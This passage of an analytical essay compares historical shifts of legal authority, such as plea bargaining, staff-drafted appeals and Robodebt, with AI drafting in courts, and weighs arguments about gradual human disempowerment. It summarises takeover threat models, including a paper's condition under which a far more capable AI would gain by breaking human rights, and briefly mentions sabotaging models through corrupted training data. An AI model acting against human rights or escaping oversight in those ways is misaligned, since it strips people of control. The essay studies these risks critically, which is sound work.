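Some people would object to a machine deciding even if it performed better than a human. The Quebec guidelines call judging "an intrinsically human function", and Opperman objected that a machine might have decided at all, whether or not it decided well. Some US Supreme Court justices took a similar view of lie detectors, reserving judgements about honesty for the jury. Someone who holds this view has no reason to treat Lobel's comparison as decisive, but also no reason to accept a draft that a judge signed without considering it.

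Lobel also opposes a general right to know that AI produced a decision, because she thinks disclosure can encourage irrational distrust. But without disclosure, the parties could not give the informed consent that the AI arbitrator depends on, and a tenant might never think to ask whether a judge had decided his case.

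## How far the historical cases apply to AI

Prosecutors, staff lawyers and the designers of benefit formulas all took over decisions that the law had given to someone else. None of these cases involved a system like the AI of 2026, which can read a file, reason about it and write the order. The older cases are a guide to AI only where AI changes institutions in the same way. Some of the differences are reasons to expect more change from AI than in the older cases, and others are reasons to expect less.

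### Differences that could make AI's effect larger

Most of the older legal changes affected one stage of the work. When American prosecutors began to set sentences through plea bargains, a judge still had to accept the plea. When staff attorneys began to draft appeal decisions, lawyers still wrote the briefs and judges still voted. People at the other stages could notice a mistake, even if they often didn't. A general-purpose AI model can sort a rent claim, summarise the file, find the precedents and write the order, so one misunderstanding can pass through all four stages before a person sees it.

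AI's lack of ability used to prevent this, but that barrier is weakening. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a judge needs far less time than that for an ordinary rent file. The comparison is loose because software is easier to check than a dispute about facts. Legal writing has also changed quickly. In January 2026 Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a paper that the AI model Claude had helped him draft, though he had thought of nearly all the points himself, according to Paul Horwitz's review in Jotwell. In June, TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reported that he had shared a complete law review article that Claude Fable 5 wrote in less than an hour. His prompt left the model to come up with a "groundbreaking and persuasive theory".

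Institutions also tend to buy from a few suppliers, so errors can repeat. Suppose 100 courts each rely on their own clerk, and each clerk has a 5 per cent chance of misreading a new rule about repairs. About five courts will get the rule wrong, and a tenant's lawyer can cite the other 95. If all 100 courts instead rely on one model with the same chance of error, there is a 5 per cent chance that they all get the rule wrong, leaving the lawyer with no correct ruling to cite. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this argument about essential institutions in general, but does not report it as a finding.

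Robodebt's formula was an early example of a shared error within one agency. But a shared error is easier to expose and correct than separate ones. Dutch campaigners examined only a few voting computers, but the flaws they found were evidence against all the others.

The speed of change also differs. The King's Bench used its fictions for about three centuries, and plea bargaining was more than 160 years old when the Supreme Court approved it in 1970. Most of the AI projects that Brazil's courts reported in 2025 had started that year or the year before. A legislative response after three years would have been very early for plea bargaining, but it may be late for software that a court can install in a month. Rapid change is easier to reverse in one respect, because the judges who worked without the software are still in office, whereas by 1970 hardly any American judge could remember a time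 when juries decided most felony cases.

Courts may also have to change because of AI they never adopted. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studies people who use public AI tools to bring federal civil cases without a lawyer. It finds that the tools may help more people write complaints and get into court, though not necessarily win. If litigants adopt them faster than courts can adapt to the extra filings, AI may "reshape legal institutions from the bottom up". Requiring approval for the court's own software would not prevent this. The extra work would also give judges a reason to want drafting software, much as injury claims gave Massachusetts judges a reason to welcome guilty pleas.

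Finally, a court can automate the review as well. Suppose the invented rent court buys a second program, which checks the 300 monthly drafts and sends the judge only the ten it marks as doubtful. She reads those ten closely and signs the rest. The second program then determines which tenants get a judge's attention, and if both programs use the same model, it may miss the same emails about a broken boiler that the first missed. The second program could still do better than human reviewers, who let many false fraud findings through in Michigan.

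### Refusal, persuasion and replacement

In the older legal cases, power moved from some people to others. Whoever gained it could refuse an order, change their mind after hearing an argument, or lose their job.

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) give an extreme example of refusal in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. When an early-warning system reported American missiles, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders by not passing on the alert, which was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for such disobedience.

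Refusal achieved much less in courts and welfare offices. Neither the Australian tribunal members who rejected income averaging nor Richard Posner, who objected to staff memoranda, changed the general practice. Even so, the government lawyers who warned against averaging in 2014 left a document that the Royal Commission could use, whereas a drafting program does not write such a warning unless somebody asks it to.

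AI models do refuse some requests. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites tests in which Chinese models declined to answer politically sensitive questions, consistent with China's content rules. But unlike Petrov, who broke the rule he had, a model that refuses for this reason is following a rule that a company or government chose.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) discusses an old business technique of investing first and getting approval later, which fits MERS fairly well. Veitch argues that autonomous AI breaks with this pattern because law guides people by giving them reasons and threatening sanctions, and an AI agent responds to neither. Even an authoritarian state cannot imprison an agent or rely on its loyalty.

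Veitch's argument is strongest for agents that control their own money and computing power and can move across borders. A court's drafting program comes from a supplier under contract, and a judge signs the orders, so the law can be enforced against both. The program may even be easier to replace than a person, because ending a contract is simpler than removing a judge. That advantage shrinks if rival suppliers use the same underlying model, or if the court's templates work with only one product.

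### Publicity and resistance

Americans learned how common guilty pleas were from surveys in the 1920s, after such pleas had dominated the courts in some cities for more than half a century. Courts' use of AI has received far more attention at an earlier stage. Within about four years of ChatGPT's release, researchers had surveyed federal judges, senators had questioned two of them about faulty rulings, and courts in several countries had written rules. Courts can also have software log its own use, as Brazil requires.

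The American public is wary too. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in each (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

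Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios neglect how people act on such feelings. He examines one by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Both describe feedback that makes the risks worse, but in his view neither allows for feedback that slows them. In both, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas earlier upheavals provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

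Resistance to AI has already begun. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which sought rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine breakers were. He also expects a rival bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry. Because people act on what they expect, he argues, conflict over powerful AI could change how it develops before it arrives. Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

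He concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI and that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. He also accepts that governments that suppress a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest interrupted them.

The polls fit his argument, but they measure attitudes to AI in general, and public hostility does not necessarily change how officials work, as California's ban on some plea bargains showed. Resistance is also less likely when people cannot see the automation. The textile workers knew which machines threatened their wages, but a tenant who receives a signed order has no reason to suspect that a program drafted it, and the judge who uses the program keeps her job. Opponents of lie detectors and voting computers could at least point to a specific act that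 someone could forbid. In a court with a backlog, the judges and administrators may well side with the loyalists.

Jedlička's argument is stronger against the idea of one worldwide slide into disempowerment. He expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. If he is right, some countries will probably keep human procedures that others could copy, which would make the change easier to reverse.

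### Three ways AI might weaken an institution

Hartzog and Silbey are far more pessimistic. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that the harm comes from using AI as its makers intended, so better privacy or equality rules would not prevent it. They describe three mechanisms, each of which can be partly tested against the earlier evidence.

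**AI erodes expertise.** When a tool seems good enough, institutions replace people with it to save money. The remaining staff lose practice and spend their time fixing the tool's mistakes, and experienced workers no longer train successors. The Dutch student-grant system fits this description, since clerks who typed in forms replaced its officials. But Dutch councils managed to return to paper ballots, and Virginia's judges seemed to rely less on their risk score over time. Researchers have rarely measured lost skill directly, so this mechanism is plausible but largely untested in courts.

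Hartzog and Silbey add that AI can recombine old ideas but rarely produces original ones, because it depends on past data. This claim now looks weaker, since AI models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

**AI removes deliberation from decisions.** Developers make moral choices when they design a system, and the people who use it may not notice. The system also removes points where somebody would have stopped to think or object. The historical cases support this mechanism best. The designers of Michigan's system chose what would count as fraud, and Robodebt removed the officers' checks.

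But neither system needed modern AI. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 and cannot explain how its AI reached the figure. Robodebt's averaging, by contrast, was simple arithmetic, yet it lasted for years. An explainable system may still be arbitrary if nobody in charge wants to hear the explanation. Human judges can also leave out their real reasons, as the war crimes experiment showed.

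**AI isolates people.** If workers consult a machine instead of each other, they get less practice in handling disagreement and feel less committed to a common purpose. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague, in which 54 per cent then saw the colleague as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. The historical cases offer little evidence about relations between colleagues. They show officials withdrawing from the public, as when Robodebt sent people to a website to disprove a debt. But the agency did this to save labour, and could have done it without AI.

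Perlman's January paper was a reply to Hartzog and Silbey. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces his summary. He thinks they compare AI with ideal courts and universities, when real ones often fall short. For a person who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all, rather than a competent lawyer. He wants people to study actual institutions and sort the useful applications of AI from the harmful ones.

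A study quoted in Spill's *Eventually the Steam Drill Always Wins* made this kind of comparison for law teaching. Law professors judged answers from AI tools and from other professors. They flagged about 3 per cent of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model now well out of date, as potentially misleading to students. The rate for individual professors' answers ranged from 1 per cent to almost 40 per cent.

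Perlman's objection is a good answer to the claim that AI must make institutions worse. Human decisions can be poor, as the arbitrary ones made by the early Dutch student-grant officials show. But comparing the quality of human and AI decisions does not show who controls them. A model that writes better rent orders than an overworked judge still takes the decision away from her, and the improvement may make people less willing to return it to her.

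Horwitz sees the dispute as between ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Perlman favours, and a precautionary approach, which makes sense if the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible. He also suggests that AI is an accelerant on "a house that's already on fire", because commitment to institutional roles had declined before it arrived. The spread of staff-drafted appeals and guilty pleas partly supports him, since it shows that American courts had moved much of their work away from judges and juries long before AI.

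### From a changed court to a loss of human control

Even on the most pessimistic reading of the historical cases, humanity did not lose control of anything, because prosecutors, jurors, court officers and software designers are all people. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three steps from delegated authority to permanent disempowerment: people hand over important decisions, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic way to restore it. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence of the first does not establish the other two.

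The step from courts to humanity as a whole requires at least four further premises.

| Premise | Closest historical case | What the case lacks |
|---|---|---|
| No person effectively directs the systems | Robodebt's formula | Officials designed it and could switch it off |
| Most major institutions change together | Guilty pleas across American courts | Legislators and voters kept their own powers |
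| The results depart seriously from what people want | Michigan's false fraud findings | Courts and legislators recognised the errors and acted |
| People cannot take the power back | Alaska's ban on plea bargaining, which did not revive jury trials | Alaskans could still have changed the law or the courts |

Kulveit and colleagues accept all four as a serious possibility. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage to their account, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams work faster but reflect the assistants' values more than those of their human members, important work could move away from what people want while humans still appear to do it. This could happen in a court if judges who readily accept AI drafts clear more cases and administrators expect other judges to match them.

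History gives no general support for the premise that institutions transformed without approval turn against human interests. Slade's Case and the arrival of defence lawyers both improved English trials in important respects, although nobody had approved either change as a whole beforehand. Showing that automated institutions would turn out differently requires evidence about the AI systems themselves.

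The sharpest disagreement is over whether people could take the power back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that they could not, in a future with AI at least as capable as humans. In its account, institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the ability to do the work and can no longer challenge the results, which makes the arrangement irreversible. The early part of this account resembles Robodebt, whose savings depended on removing officers' checks. No historical case supports the last part, and people did challenge Robodebt and end it.

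*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, considers whether its proposals would speed up disempowerment and argues that humans will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". The Dutch return to paper ballots shows that such powers can work. But legislation helps only if officials carry it out and legislators can find out what needs changing. Finding out would be harder if legislators relied on AI for advice, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

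*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for when rights and contracts would keep protecting people from a far more capable AI. The AI's losses from going without human cooperation and from a conflict must together exceed the share of resources that humans need. Suppose humans need 5 units, and the AI would lose 4 without their cooperation and 3 in a conflict. The total of 7 exceeds 5, so the AI gains by respecting their rights. If automation reduces the first loss to 1 and the second to 2, the total is only 3, and the protection fails. According to the paper, this result would change if laws still bound the AI after humans had lost their leverage.

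The closest human parallel is the rentier state, which can neglect its taxpayers. But that condition treats the AI as a party with its own interests that can bargain and break its promises. No such party appears in the history of courts and welfare offices, and a program that drafts rent orders doesn't have to be one. Anyone who accepts the condition therefore also has to argue that future AI systems will act on their own behalf.

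The premise that the loss is permanent is the hardest to test against any historical record. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Jury trials have been rare in American criminal courts for generations, yet a legislature could still pay for more of them. The lack of a precedent does not show that permanent loss is impossible either, because every earlier institution needed people to run it.
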